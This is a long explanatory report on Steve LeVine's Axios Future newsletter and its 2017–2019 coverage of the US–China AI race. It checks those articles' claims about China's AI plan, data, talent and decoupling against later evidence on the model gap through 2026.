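# Steve LeVine's coverage of the US–China race in AI and technology at Axios Future

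## The newsletter and its reading of China's 2017 AI plan

Steve LeVine is an American journalist who edited Future, a newsletter on technology and its economic and political effects, at the US news site Axios from June 2017 to August 2019. During those years, the idea of a race between the United States and China in artificial intelligence took hold in Washington, and the newsletter covered it often. LeVine had previously spent 18 years as a foreign correspondent in the former Soviet Union, Pakistan and the Philippines, run a bureau for the Wall Street Journal, and written books on Caspian oil, Vladimir Putin's Russia and the geopolitics of lithium-ion batteries. When he left the business site Quartz for Axios, he told Talking Biz News, a site that covers business journalism, that the shift to automation was "at least equivalent" to the Soviet collapse as a story. He planned to follow it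 from the laboratory to lost jobs and then to political turbulence in the US and Europe, but did not mention China.

The Axios newsletter began as a weekly called Future of Work. LeVine organized the first issue, of 4 June 2017, around the question "Is this time different?", meaning whether robots would now destroy jobs faster than people could create them. The newsletter was still called Future of Work on 21 March 2018, though that issue's lead item was about China's demands for Western companies' technology secrets. By 9 May 2018, LeVine was welcoming readers to a "newly expanded, twice-weekly Future".

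That May issue is typical of the format. The lead item, under the recurring label "1 big thing", is about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of ports, railways and pipelines across some 65 countries. It opens with a two-sentence summary, followed by short paragraphs with labels such as "Quick take" and "Why it matters", remarks from a Georgetown historian and a think-tank researcher, and a link to a longer version. Shorter items follow, ending with a light one about a martial arts champion who wants her sport to be nicer. By 2019 each issue listed its own word count, usually around 1,200. A claim gets a sentence or two and perhaps a comment from one expert, which leaves little room for qualification.

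LeVine did not write everything in the newsletter. In the Axios issue of 1 July 2018 he introduced Kaveh Waddell as the team's artificial intelligence reporter, and Erica Pandey wrote that day's lead item, on China and blockchain. The newsletter marked such pieces with phrases like "Kaveh writes". Waddell also reported the lead item of the 10 July 2019 issue, on American and Chinese competition over AI standards. LeVine signed off in the issue of 23 August 2019 ("This is my last day at Axios") and handed Future to Waddell and Pandey. Days later Thompson (2019), in *Steve LeVine joins Medium*, reported his next job as Medium's editor at large. The issue of 2 November 2019 leads with the politics of the US–China technology contest and sometimes sounds like his work, but it no longer lists him.

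### What China's government set out in July 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The science minister, Wan Gang, had announced on 29 June that a national plan running to 2030 was coming, according to The China Project's *State-led artificial intelligence push* (2017). DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, gives the plan's goals in three steps.

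| By | Standing of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, some technologies world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; the world's "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

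Cadell and Jourdan (2017), in *China aims to become world leader in AI, challenges U.S. dominance*, a Reuters report, converted the first two core-industry targets to about $22 billion and $59 billion. Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, put the 2030 target at roughly $150 billion. These are targets for the size of the industry, not a budget. Laskai estimated the industry's actual size in 2017 at around 10 billion yuan. On that figure, it had to grow fifteenfold in about three years to meet the first target, and then less than sevenfold over the following ten to meet the last. The steep first increase suggests that the planners may have counted the industry more generously than Laskai did.

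The State Council ranked China second in the world for scientific papers and patents on AI, but conceded that the country lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and that its supply of top talent was "far from meeting demand". Much of the document concerns domestic uses of AI, including care for an ageing population, hospitals, farms, traffic, courts, surveillance and what the government calls social stability.

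Defence is also one of the plan's six "focus tasks". The State Council wanted regular channels between universities, companies and the military industry, with technology moving in both directions, and it wanted AI to support military command and defence equipment. The task takes up a single paragraph, though national security also appears in the opening pages and among the overall aims. In her part of the commentary *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Elsa Kania, one of the translators, expected the Chinese military to draw on civilian advances, but warned that moving a breakthrough from one domain to the other would not always be straightforward.

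The State Council promised to "deepen international cooperation on AI laws and regulations", help set up international AI organisations and welcome foreign companies' research centres. It also promised to help Chinese AI companies buy foreign firms, invest in foreign start-ups and open laboratories abroad. Kania predicted friction over those purchases, since Washington was already debating whether to review Chinese investment in Silicon Valley more strictly. Much of the cooperation on offer was a way to bring foreign knowledge to China.

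### "China declares AI war with U.S."

Axios covered the plan within days in *China declares AI war with U.S*. The article's web address contains a misleading December 2017 date. The text describes the plan as "released Thursday", and an archive page, Axios' *Sunday's technology stories* (2017), lists the article under 23 July. Dates in Axios addresses from this period are generally unreliable. The address of the Axios announcement of Future of Work (2017) also has a December date, although the announcement gives 4 June as the upcoming debut date. *China declares AI war with U.S* has no byline. The subject was part of LeVine's beat, but that is not enough to attribute the article to him, so this report credits Axios.

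Axios began with the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the world's top player, Ke Jie of China, in May 2017. Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's match. Citing the New York Times, Axios wrote that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment, a reference to the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch shocked the United States into a national technology effort.

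The evidence behind this was thin. AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030*, a republication of the Times report, attributes the Sputnik comparison to two professors. Quartz noted that they had advised the government on AI and that the Times did not name them. Others soon repeated the comparison without adding a witness from inside the government. Clark (2017) made it in *Issue 52* of the newsletter Import AI, a day after Axios did, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee retold the Ke Jie match as China's Sputnik moment in a 2018 book.

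There are better reasons to think the matches mattered. More than 280 million people, most of them Chinese, watched Lee Sedol lose to AlphaGo, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Within months, a publication from the Chinese military's joint command centre argued that AlphaGo had shown AI's "enormous potential" in combat command, according to *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) linked the matches with Chinese military thinking six weeks before the plan came out.

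The timing, however, makes it unlikely that Ke's defeat in May 2017 suddenly prompted the plan. Wan Gang announced the plan about a month after the match, and the State Council finished it on 8 July. Few governments could write a document that affects nearly every national science programme and clear it with the ministries that quickly. Laskai pointed out that ministries, provinces and large cities such as Shanghai had already issued their own AI policies. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) said that China's technology companies had invested heavily "well before the government set targets". Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) pointed to a different American prompt, the three reports on AI that the Obama administration published in late 2016. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of work already under way, and its 2016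 match is more likely to have done so than the 2017 one.

Axios wrote that China planned to "catch up to the U.S. in AI research by 2020" and become the world's premier centre for AI innovation by 2030. It reported the 2030 goal accurately, but for 2020 it named the United States where the State Council had written "globally advanced levels". The Chinese text compares China with "developed countries" and does not name the US. Axios's reading was reasonable because the US led the field, and a year later researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing themselves described "a race of 'two giants'". CNAS reported that China's leaders considered the 2020 goal for the industry met by mid-2018. It agreed, with caveats about talent and chips. On the 2030 goal, Axios (2026) wrote in July 2026 that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

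The claim about money is weaker. Axios compared expected Chinese spending with figures from a 2016 White House paper, which put unclassified federal AI research at about $1 billion a year in 2015 and 2016, plus billions more from American companies. Axios first admitted that "comprehensive numbers aren't out there" and wrote only of an "indication" that China would spend much more. A few lines later, it dropped this caution and referred to "China's suggestion of multiples of U.S. spending" over the following 15 years.

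The forecast of a multibillion-dollar programme came from the same two professors, not from the State Council, as the summary in ETCentric's *China Issues Plan to Become the World's AI Leader by 2030* shows. The State Council's plan gave no spending total. It referred to using existing funds, to investment from banks, venture capital and companies, and to a financing system "dominated by the market".

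Axios seems to have been right that China was spending more on AI than the United States, though the evidence could not yet support the size of the gap. By early 2019 CNAS judged that Chinese national and local spending on AI, though undisclosed, was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars", and at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion. But a regional pledge for industry over an unstated number of years is not directly comparable to one year of federal research grants, and the American figure leaves out classified work and private money.

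Axios then turned from spending to President Trump, whose administration was "trying to dial back" government science budgets and, according to the article, discouraging foreign students from staying. Clark drew the same contrast more strongly, writing that the US "consistently cuts its own science funding". Axios's wording was better, because in July 2017 there were only budget proposals, and Congress decides American budgets.

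The article ends by discussing power, quoting a blog post by Derrick Harris of the newsletter Architecht. Harris thought the commercial market was big enough for both countries but called geopolitics "a different story", because Chinese funding for military, surveillance and basic research could leave other countries behind. Adelyn Zhou of the AI firm Topbots, quoted last, told Axios that worrying about Chinese investment was no use "if you cut financial support". Zhou is the only person in the article who spoke to Axios directly. The rest came from the Times, the White House paper and Harris's blog. The full English translation of the plan did not appear until 1 August, nine days after the article.

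### A war, a wish list or a signal

The plan does not support the headline. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wrote of seizing the "strategic initiative", but it did not declare war on the United States or anyone else. Other newsrooms covered the same document differently. The Associated Press report, *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030* (Mcdonald, 2017), kept to the announcement. The South China Morning Post, like Axios, chose a dramatic headline, *World dominance in three steps*.

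Specialists who read the Chinese text saw the plan as more bureaucratic. In his part of a commentary written with colleagues, Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre called it a legacy of central planning and compared it to a Santa's list, with many objectives but little about how to reach them. Unlike the American Moon landing, which had one clear aim, the plan had dozens, some of them included to placate rival departments. Creemers thought its drafters were mainly concerned with problems at home, so it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination. Laskai agreed that it contained few concrete steps, and read it both as a signal to officials about what the leadership valued and as an attempt by the science ministry to regain control of high technology. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, two more of the translators, doubted that government planners would lead at all when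 private companies had the data and could pay for the talent.

Even on these readings, the plan had substance and could pose a threat. Creemers himself expected considerable resources to follow it. Kania found an "extensive and detailed agenda" with significant funding, and thought China might surpass the United States. Allen, in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, feared that America could lose the contest without new money and a strategy. Specialists thus disagreed about how worried to be, and some shared Axios's concern about Chinese ambition, but none of those who translated the text shared its view of the plan as war. The war framing has persisted since the article, and *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews how writers justify it and the many ways to challenge it.

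Axios' *The next big U.S.-China competition*, also from 2017, ran in a separate weekly, Axios China, but is easy to credit to LeVine by mistake. In the Axios China issue of 8 December 2017, that newsletter's writer calls it "my full story". In the same paragraph, the writer refers readers to LeVine's own "deep dive" into a white paper in which Kai-Fu Lee and Triolo argued that China had structural advantages in AI.

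## Data, talent and research freedom: who was expected to win

In the white paper that LeVine wrote about in late 2017, Kai-Fu Lee and Paul Triolo expected China to catch up in AI because its consumers produced more data. Lee, a former head of Google China, ran the venture capital firm Sinovation, and Triolo was at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. Eurasia Group promised that the paper would cover both where China lagged and where it was "leap-frogging ahead". Axios' *New paper*, which has no byline but is almost certainly LeVine's "deep dive", gave more space to the leapfrogging. Within four months, Axios also published the opposite argument, that China might never catch up because its researchers could not change course.

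### More data against better scientists

Lee and Triolo's main figures, as Axios reported them, were that Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans, used phones for food delivery 10 times as much and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. Each transaction left a record that a company's software could learn from. Lee and Triolo called this advantage "insurmountable by other countries".

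GZERO Media (2017), Eurasia Group's news outlet, gave the payment and food figures as national totals and added that China had three times as many mobile phone users. By those figures, the average Chinese user paid about 17 times as much by phone as the average American and ordered food a little over three times as often. Americans also paid mostly by card, which leaves a record too, so the gap in data about what people buy was smaller than the gap in phone payments.

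Lee thought data would beat better scientists because of how deep learning works. A deep learning program adjusts a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit the examples it has seen. Lee named computing power, technical talent and data as the ingredients. In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, a quotation site, he argued that talent "begins to show diminishing returns" past a certain threshold, after which data makes the difference, so an average engineer with far more data could outperform a world-leading expert. The argument is plausible if researchers publish their methods, as most did at the time, because a competitor can copy a published method but not another company's customer records. An advantage in data could also grow. Fortune (2021) described how companies with huge data sets built better systems and outcompeted newcomers, and applied the same reasoning to countries.

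Lee and Triolo argued that China also had a political advantage, because its officials put up fewer obstacles, while American governments got caught in "endless debates" and organised labour tried to delay projects such as autonomous trucks. Lee had a financial interest in the conclusion, since his firm invested in Chinese technology companies.

There were good objections to the data argument well before the current generation of AI. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither country had a general advantage in data, because data is useful for particular tasks. Records from WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app, help a company sell things but do little for a weapons designer. American technology companies had at least as many users as their Chinese counterparts, spread over more countries, which made their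 data more varied. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, with no outside data. Axios had raised a different doubt in *Small, narrow — and revolutionary AI* (2018), which reported that technology leaders were urging businesses to work with small data sets and narrow goals.

Neither consumer data nor small data proved decisive. Today's leading models learn mainly from text, computer code and images, so records of bicycle rides are of little use to them. When The Wire China scored the two countries in March 2026, it used six factors, none of which was data: power generation, data centres, semiconductors, model capabilities, popularity with users and revenue. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, describes a race to build larger models that is turning into a race for computing power and then for capital. Lee was right that quantity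 would matter more than individual brilliance, but the scarce resource turned out to be computing power.

Data still matters in forms that Lee and Triolo did not emphasise. Several Chinese laboratories have trained models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, described this to Congress in his testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). He also reported that Chinese local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data. In both cases the developers had to obtain the data deliberately, because consumers were not generating it. Sinolytics, a consultancy, still describes China's data "potential" as something government programmes could unlock, and calls chips the most pressing vulnerability.

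The paper's forecasts for particular businesses look too favourable to China so far. Lee and Triolo expected Alibaba to hold its own against Amazon, and Tencent to "lead Facebook". In cloud computing, the business closest to AI, The Wire China put the combined quarterly revenue of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over $86 billion, and that of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei at less than $8 billion. Lee and Triolo also expected Chinese companies, then two years behind in self-driving technology, to become at least co-leaders. Chan wrote in 2026 that the industry still widely regarded two American systems, Waymo's and Tesla's, as the leaders, although he thought China was better placed to make robots in large numbers.

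### Freedom to start over

*Chinese AI isn't beating the U.S. yet*, published by Axios on 13 March 2018, made the opposing case. It argued that because nobody knew which line of research would lead to a machine of greater than human intelligence, the lead belonged to whoever could drop a failing approach. Researchers in the United States and Canada could do that without asking permission, and Axios wrote that they had recently "more or less started over". In China, according to Manny Medina, the head of the Seattle software company Outreach.io, starting over "would be unthinkable". On this view, China could not lead while it waited for others to choose the direction of research.

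The article's best evidence came from Go. In January 2018 Tencent's program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, China's champion, even though Ke had a two-stone head start. Axios first cited the win as support for Lee's view that China had already drawn level, then added that Tencent had taken inspiration from DeepMind's published description of AlphaGo Zero. The episode supports both sides of the argument, since Tencent was following DeepMind but did so quickly, which it could do because DeepMind had published its work.

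The sourcing was narrow for such a broad claim about a country. Axios referred to "a number of AI experts" and named three, two of whom, Medina and the engineer Yifei Huang, worked at the same company. The third, Chris Nicholson of the AI firm Skymind, whose investors included Tencent, was mainly worried about American complacency and called the contest "our race to lose". The article quoted nobody who worked in a Chinese laboratory.

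LeVine took up some readers' objections in the issue of 21 March 2018. Bart Riley, a battery expert, told him that the US had lasting strengths "but China learns fast". LeVine then "called around for more of this side of the debate". He wrote in the first person, which makes this exchange one of the clearer examples of his own reporting on the race.

Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, answered by separating research from development. He told Axios that even if researchers made no further major advances, they had already done enough for "hundreds or thousands of important applications". He said a shortage of people trained to build those applications was holding companies back, but that China was "in good shape" in this respect. Moore thought the next Googles and Amazons had a good chance of coming from China. If he was right, the freedom to start over mattered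 much less than the March article supposed, at least commercially.

Hector Abruña, a battery researcher at Cornell University, said that China's best students still went to leading American universities, but that many now went home to work in top laboratories, and that Chinese science had improved dramatically as a result. Riley and Abruña both came from the battery field, which LeVine had covered in a book. They knew Chinese science at first hand, but AI was not their specialty.

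The record since then does not support the idea of a restart. The March article did not specify what researchers had abandoned, but it was probably referring to comments by Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto. In September 2017 he had said that the field should throw away back-propagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's values, and begin again. Researchers kept using back-propagation, and the large models of 2026 still depend on it. Imbrie and colleagues had already described the latest advances as the result of "decades of refinements" and expected future progress to look less like a space race.

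Scaling up did not account for all the progress either. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, found that the best scores then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. This was a real change of method, and Americans made it first, but they added it to existing networks, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months later. R1 scored about 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with roughly 137 for the smaller of OpenAI's early reasoning models and 143 for the full version released in December 2024.

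Chinese laboratories have also changed course. According to Huxiu, Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, had relied on distillation and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. For Kimi K3 it relied instead on a much larger first round of training, with a model of around three trillion parameters, the adjustable values inside it. Chan described new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the computing and memory a model needs, and wrote that American researchers recognise such work as genuine innovation. The March article wrongly treated China as a single organisation that had to give permission. Its claim that the largest new directions would come from North America was better supported.

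Moore's forecast is harder to settle before 2030. Chan argued that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about reaching human-level intelligence first, a distinction close to Moore's. Developers around the world now download more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. But Huxiu put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with over $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic.

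### Who had the researchers

Two months after Abruña's claim about returning scientists, the issue of 9 May 2018 reported statistics that gave it some support. Citing China's Ministry of Education, it said that about 82% of Chinese who studied abroad between 1978 and 2016 had gone home. It also reported 425,200 returnees in 2016, an increase of 159,600, or 58%, over 2012. The 2016 total was wrong. The ministry's own totals were 432,500 for 2016 and 272,900 for 2012, which match the increase and percentage that Axios reported.

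More seriously, these figures cover students of every subject and level, so they are weak evidence about AI researchers. A country could receive hundreds of thousands of business graduates and still lose most of its best computer scientists. The item was mostly about how hard returning graduates found it to get good jobs. "Landing a good job in China is very, very difficult," one of them told the newsletter.

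Joy Dantong Ma of the Paulson Institute, a Chicago think tank, studied those scientists in MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, received more than 4,800 papers for its 2018 meeting, accepted 1,011 and chose only 30 for oral presentation. Those 30 papers had 113 authors. Ma recorded where each one worked and where each had taken a first degree, using the location of that degree as a stand-in for country of origin.

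Sixty-eight of the authors, or 60%, worked at American institutions, four times as many as in Canada, which came second. But just 29% of all the authors had earned their first degree in the United States. Of the 68, 38 were foreigners, and more of them came from China than from any other country.

Axios' *Most top AI researchers in the U.S. are foreign* reported most of this accurately, but gave the share of top researchers who came from China as "about one in four". Ma found ten Chinese nationals among the 113 authors, or 9%. One in four is right only for the 38 foreigners working in the US. Nine of the ten were already in the US, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there. Five of the ten had finished their graduate degrees, and all five had stayed.

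Ten people at one conference are a small sample, and oral presentations identify only the very top of the field. Ma's count therefore does not address Moore's point about the much larger number of engineers needed to build products, but it does cast doubt on the idea that China's best AI scientists were going home.

Later and larger figures are consistent with this. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* cites National Science Foundation data on Chinese recipients of American doctorates in science and engineering. From the early 2000s to the late 2010s, 85% to 95% of them were still in the US at least five years after graduating. Of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83% were still there in 2023. Abruña was right if he meant that more people were returning to China, but most of those with American doctorates stayed in the US.

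But those figures leave out everyone who never moved to America, so any count of returnees would miss many of the people now building Chinese models. China now trains far more science and engineering students than the US does, and Chan told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the participants at top conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022.

The Trump administration had issued an order on American leadership in AI while making work visas harder to get and tightening legal immigration. Ma argued that if foreign researchers were America's main advantage, such restrictions would give up that advantage and push some of them "right back to China". Axios added that restrictions aimed at Chinese applicants could hurt universities first, and then the companies that hire their graduates.

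Supporters of restrictions cite theft of intellectual property and the transfer of sensitive technology, which the Quincy Institute accepts as real risks. The institute recommends controls on defined sensitive fields while keeping other research open, because broad limits deprive America of workers and give China another reason to build up its own universities. The retention figures support that view, since American employers gain nothing from students who could not enter the country. However, the figures predate the most recent restrictions. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, and a fall in new students takes years to appear in the number of doctoral graduates.

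### The blind spot and the present gap

By the end of 2018 the newsletter had printed confident arguments in both directions. Kaveh Waddell described this pattern in "The China blind spot", the lead item of 21 December, writing that the West had "swung from discounting Chinese innovation to panicking". One of his examples was the rapid growth in Chinese AI papers, which made headlines until analysts found that the work had less influence than American and European research. Another was MiningLamp, a big-data company well known in China but hardly written about in English.

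Waddell gave several reasons, including that software is harder for outsiders to inspect than a missile test. Elsa Kania told him that the Chinese government sometimes spreads confusion to send rivals towards a dead end. Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute added that Western observers focused too much on a few large cities. Kania placed the truth "somewhere in the middle", which was sensible but gave readers no way to measure it.

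Measurement has improved since then, but the swings continue. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In tests by the evaluator Arena, the model beat the best from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world overall. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, behind newer American models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In that report, the scholar Samm Sacks called the gap "narrow and fragile". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, had meanwhile found K3 significantly below the newest leading models at cyber tasks.

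Estimates in months are steadier. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 every model at the frontier of its index was American, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. For 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. That comparison is not strictly between countries, but the best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese.

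Other sources report that almost no gap is left. Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. A small percentage gap can still mean a long delay. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored less than 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch AI's index, but Google had reached the same score about eight months earlier. Months are the better measure here, because a percentage depends on where a test's scale begins.

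Scarce chips probably explain much of the remaining lag, but nobody has isolated their share. Chan attributed the computing shortage to American export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even with unrestricted access to American chips, Chinese companies could not have bought as many as American companies. Epoch AI's comparison also begins in 2023, after the first broad chip controls of October 2022, so it has no earlier period to compare against.

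America's large advantage in chips gives it only a short lead in AI. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected Chinese models to match American ones that year despite a far smaller stock of chips, and saw the American advantage in how much AI the country could run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that America had five times China's computing power but led by only three to six months. It explained that each country's chips are divided among many companies, so the size of the largest single project matters more than the national total. Chinese engineers also get more from each chip. Chan described models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and others that store their values less precisely to save space.

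US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training on American models, but analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) said this was not the only explanation for their progress. Chan also thought distillation could improve a model only to a limited extent. American companies are now trying to stop the practice. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that China's lag could grow to nine months because of this effort, export controls and the country's still-developing chip industry.

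## National security and a divided technology system

Most of the argument over data and talent was about whose companies would build better products. On 21 March 2018, Future also discussed how governments would use the technology, in an item headed "The AI war". Axios quoted two people who were worried about different dangers.

Robert Work, a deputy secretary of defense under President Obama, said that authoritarian and democratic systems operate differently, so "how we use AI will be different." He gave the example of Russia, whose president, Vladimir Putin, had said in September 2017 that the leader in AI would rule the world. Work thought that a Russia with sophisticated AI could "probe divisions of the entire society" in its covert campaigns against other countries. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon expected the race with China to be more economic and thought the next Googles might well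 be Chinese.

Work and Moore were talking about different countries, so their views did not conflict. Axios named the US and China as the top contenders, but its security example came from Russia and its evidence about China was commercial. Only a line from the Economist, about the spread of a "technosystem" under an authoritarian regime, connected the commercial contest to security. The contest Moore described would become the problem Work described only if Chinese companies acted for the Chinese state. LeVine reported on the relationship between those companies and the state three months later.

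### What LeVine saw in China

LeVine wrote Future from China between 10 and 17 June 2018. The issues from those dates are in the first person and include photographs credited to him, so the reporting is clearly his own, though much of it consists of what companies and analysts told him.

The first issue, sent from Beijing, covered two planned additions to the Belt and Road Initiative: a "digital Silk Road" to extend China's presence online, and an electricity grid linking Asia, Africa and Europe. Jonathan Hillman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told Axios that Chinese technical standards could become global ones, creating security risks for countries that relied on the technology. He compared the grid to the gas pipelines Russia had used to intimidate Europe. If China became a central node, he said, the grid "could enhance its coercive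 power".

The item had a Beijing dateline, but its sources were two outside analysts, a remark by a Chinese vice minister to the Economist and a talk at Harvard by Liu Zhenya, who ran the grid project. The web version had a more alarming headline, Axios' *China plans a global infrastructure power grab* (2018). According to the Atlantic Council (2019), Liu had described the plan quite differently in 2016, as "global but not controlled by a single country". The council added that this left open who would set the standards. Hillman's warning was conditional, and it concerned projects that Axios expected to take decades.

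The online retailer JD.com had built a warehouse in Shanghai that could ship 200,000 orders a day with four employees, all of whom serviced robots. Axios' *In China, a picture of how warehouse jobs can vanish* (2018) said, "This is the future." LeVine later explained, in Axios' *Chinese retail is winning the future* (2018), that he and other reporters had stood near this warehouse. In the Axios issue of 13 June, he described the inside of a different one, where 500 workers in two shifts processed 50,000 to 100,000 medium-sized boxes a day. Robots could mostly handle only small boxes.

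Paquette reported from inside the automated warehouse for the Washington Post story *Alone in a Chinese warehouse with only robots for company* and also found four people minding hundreds of robots. The warehouse was far from typical of JD, which had more than 500 warehouses and had not yet decided whether the labour savings justified building another like it.

*China's AI-infused corner store of the future* (Axios, 2018) describes a family grocery in Hangzhou that Alibaba had refitted with AI-backed apps and a heat sensor to count customers. The shopkeeper, An Huang, told Axios that revenue was up 30%. He said he had paid $6,000 to $7,500 for the work, and he had agreed to buy at least $1,500 of goods a month through Alibaba's platform. Alibaba said it had converted about a million such shops in a year.

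A 2017 report, Sixth Tone's *E-Commerce Giant Alibaba Ventures Offline*, describes what appears to be the same grocery. It was Alibaba's first pilot store, the owner got the refit for free, and he estimated that 1,000 other shopkeepers had come to look at it in a month. The two accounts disagree about the cost. If it was the same shop, it was a showcase, so its sales are a poor guide to sales at the other million shops.

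LeVine's explanation of the companies' motives is more relevant to security. He wrote that Xi wanted Big Tech to help carry out policies such as expanding the middle class, "so they do, because they want to survive." Jonathan Woetzel of the consultancy McKinsey told Axios that the government gives start-ups room to experiment but steps in once they grow large. Xi also needed help from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to reach his goals in AI, robotics and electric cars. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) credits LeVine by name with a later comment that again contrasted how Chinese and American companies were responding to their effects on society.

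LeVine cited the 18-year prison sentence of Wu Xiaohui, founder of the insurer Anbang, as a warning to technology executives. Anbang was one of four companies that Beijing had curbed after they bought heavily in the United States. The case shows the government's power over a large company, but Wu had not defied a technology policy.

Beth Bao, a strategist at JD's logistics arm, said the company aligned its plans with Belt and Road, and JD was running cargo by rail from Hamburg to China twice a week. The newsletter described this alignment as "sometimes deliberately" done, but Axios' *How to toady to Xi Jinping* (2018), the longer version, left out "sometimes". LeVine saw a similar "jittery slavishness" in American chief executives, who hurried to announce new jobs and factories when President Trump tweeted about them. The comparison has limits, since Chinese executives also had to fear prison.

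The trip produced good evidence that large Chinese companies followed Xi's economic goals, but no example of one handing data or technology to the military. A government that can direct a company's trains and shops could probably demand its data too, but that is an inference.

### From dual use to two zones

Five months later, in its issue of 20 November 2018, Axios Future presented that kind of inference as the basis of a new world order. The issue came from a security conference in Halifax, Nova Scotia, and opened with the statement that the global economic and technology system "appears to be breaking in two". LeVine probably wrote the lead item, which has no byline, since Waddell's contributions to the issue are marked as his.

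Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, made the argument, which Axios' *U.S. and China race to "reborder" in new Cold War* sets out most fully. She said the public and governments had begun to see advanced technology as dual use, serving armies as well as consumers. Western governments would therefore regulate technology companies to protect national security, where earlier they might have acted over privacy. This regulation would create legal and virtual borders to keep unwanted Chinese companies out of the US-led part of the world. China was "already rebordering" by walling its people off from the global internet, and the result would be an American zone and a Chinese one.

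Axios had some evidence that this was under way. Washington had tightened controls on foreign investment, and the day before the newsletter, the Commerce Department had moved towards export controls on emerging technologies, including AI and robotics. In the same issue, General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained about companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market but "don't want to work with the U.S. military". Google had pulled back from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after employees protested, while defending plans for a censored search engine in China. Dunford plainly saw commercial AI as a military asset, but he asked the companies for help and did not propose a rule.

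Two people at Halifax doubted that regulation would follow. Nicholas Burns, a former senior diplomat then at Harvard, saw a "trust-busting spirit" in Europe but was not sure it would reach the US. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware expected Congress to summon technology executives "and yell a lot", then perhaps approve nothing.

Neither objection was about barriers against China. Axios used "regulation" to cover limits on trade and investment, security rules for American companies, and action over privacy or monopoly. It cited a poll as a sign that the US was ready for regulation, in which 57% of American adults said social media giants were hurting democracy and free speech, and 55% wanted the government to regulate them. Those respondents might have had no view on Chinese robotics. The US could put up barriers against China without new domestic rules for American companies, and that is roughly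 what happened.

The idea of two systems spread quickly. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who later chaired a US commission on AI, had also predicted in 2018 that the internet would split into Chinese-led and American-led halves. In a foreword to Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, a Carnegie Endowment study, he wrote that this had come "halfway true". In August 2019, Axios co-founder Jim VandeHei wrote in the site's article *The great global decoupling* of a "decades-long cold war" and the possibility of two rival global systems.

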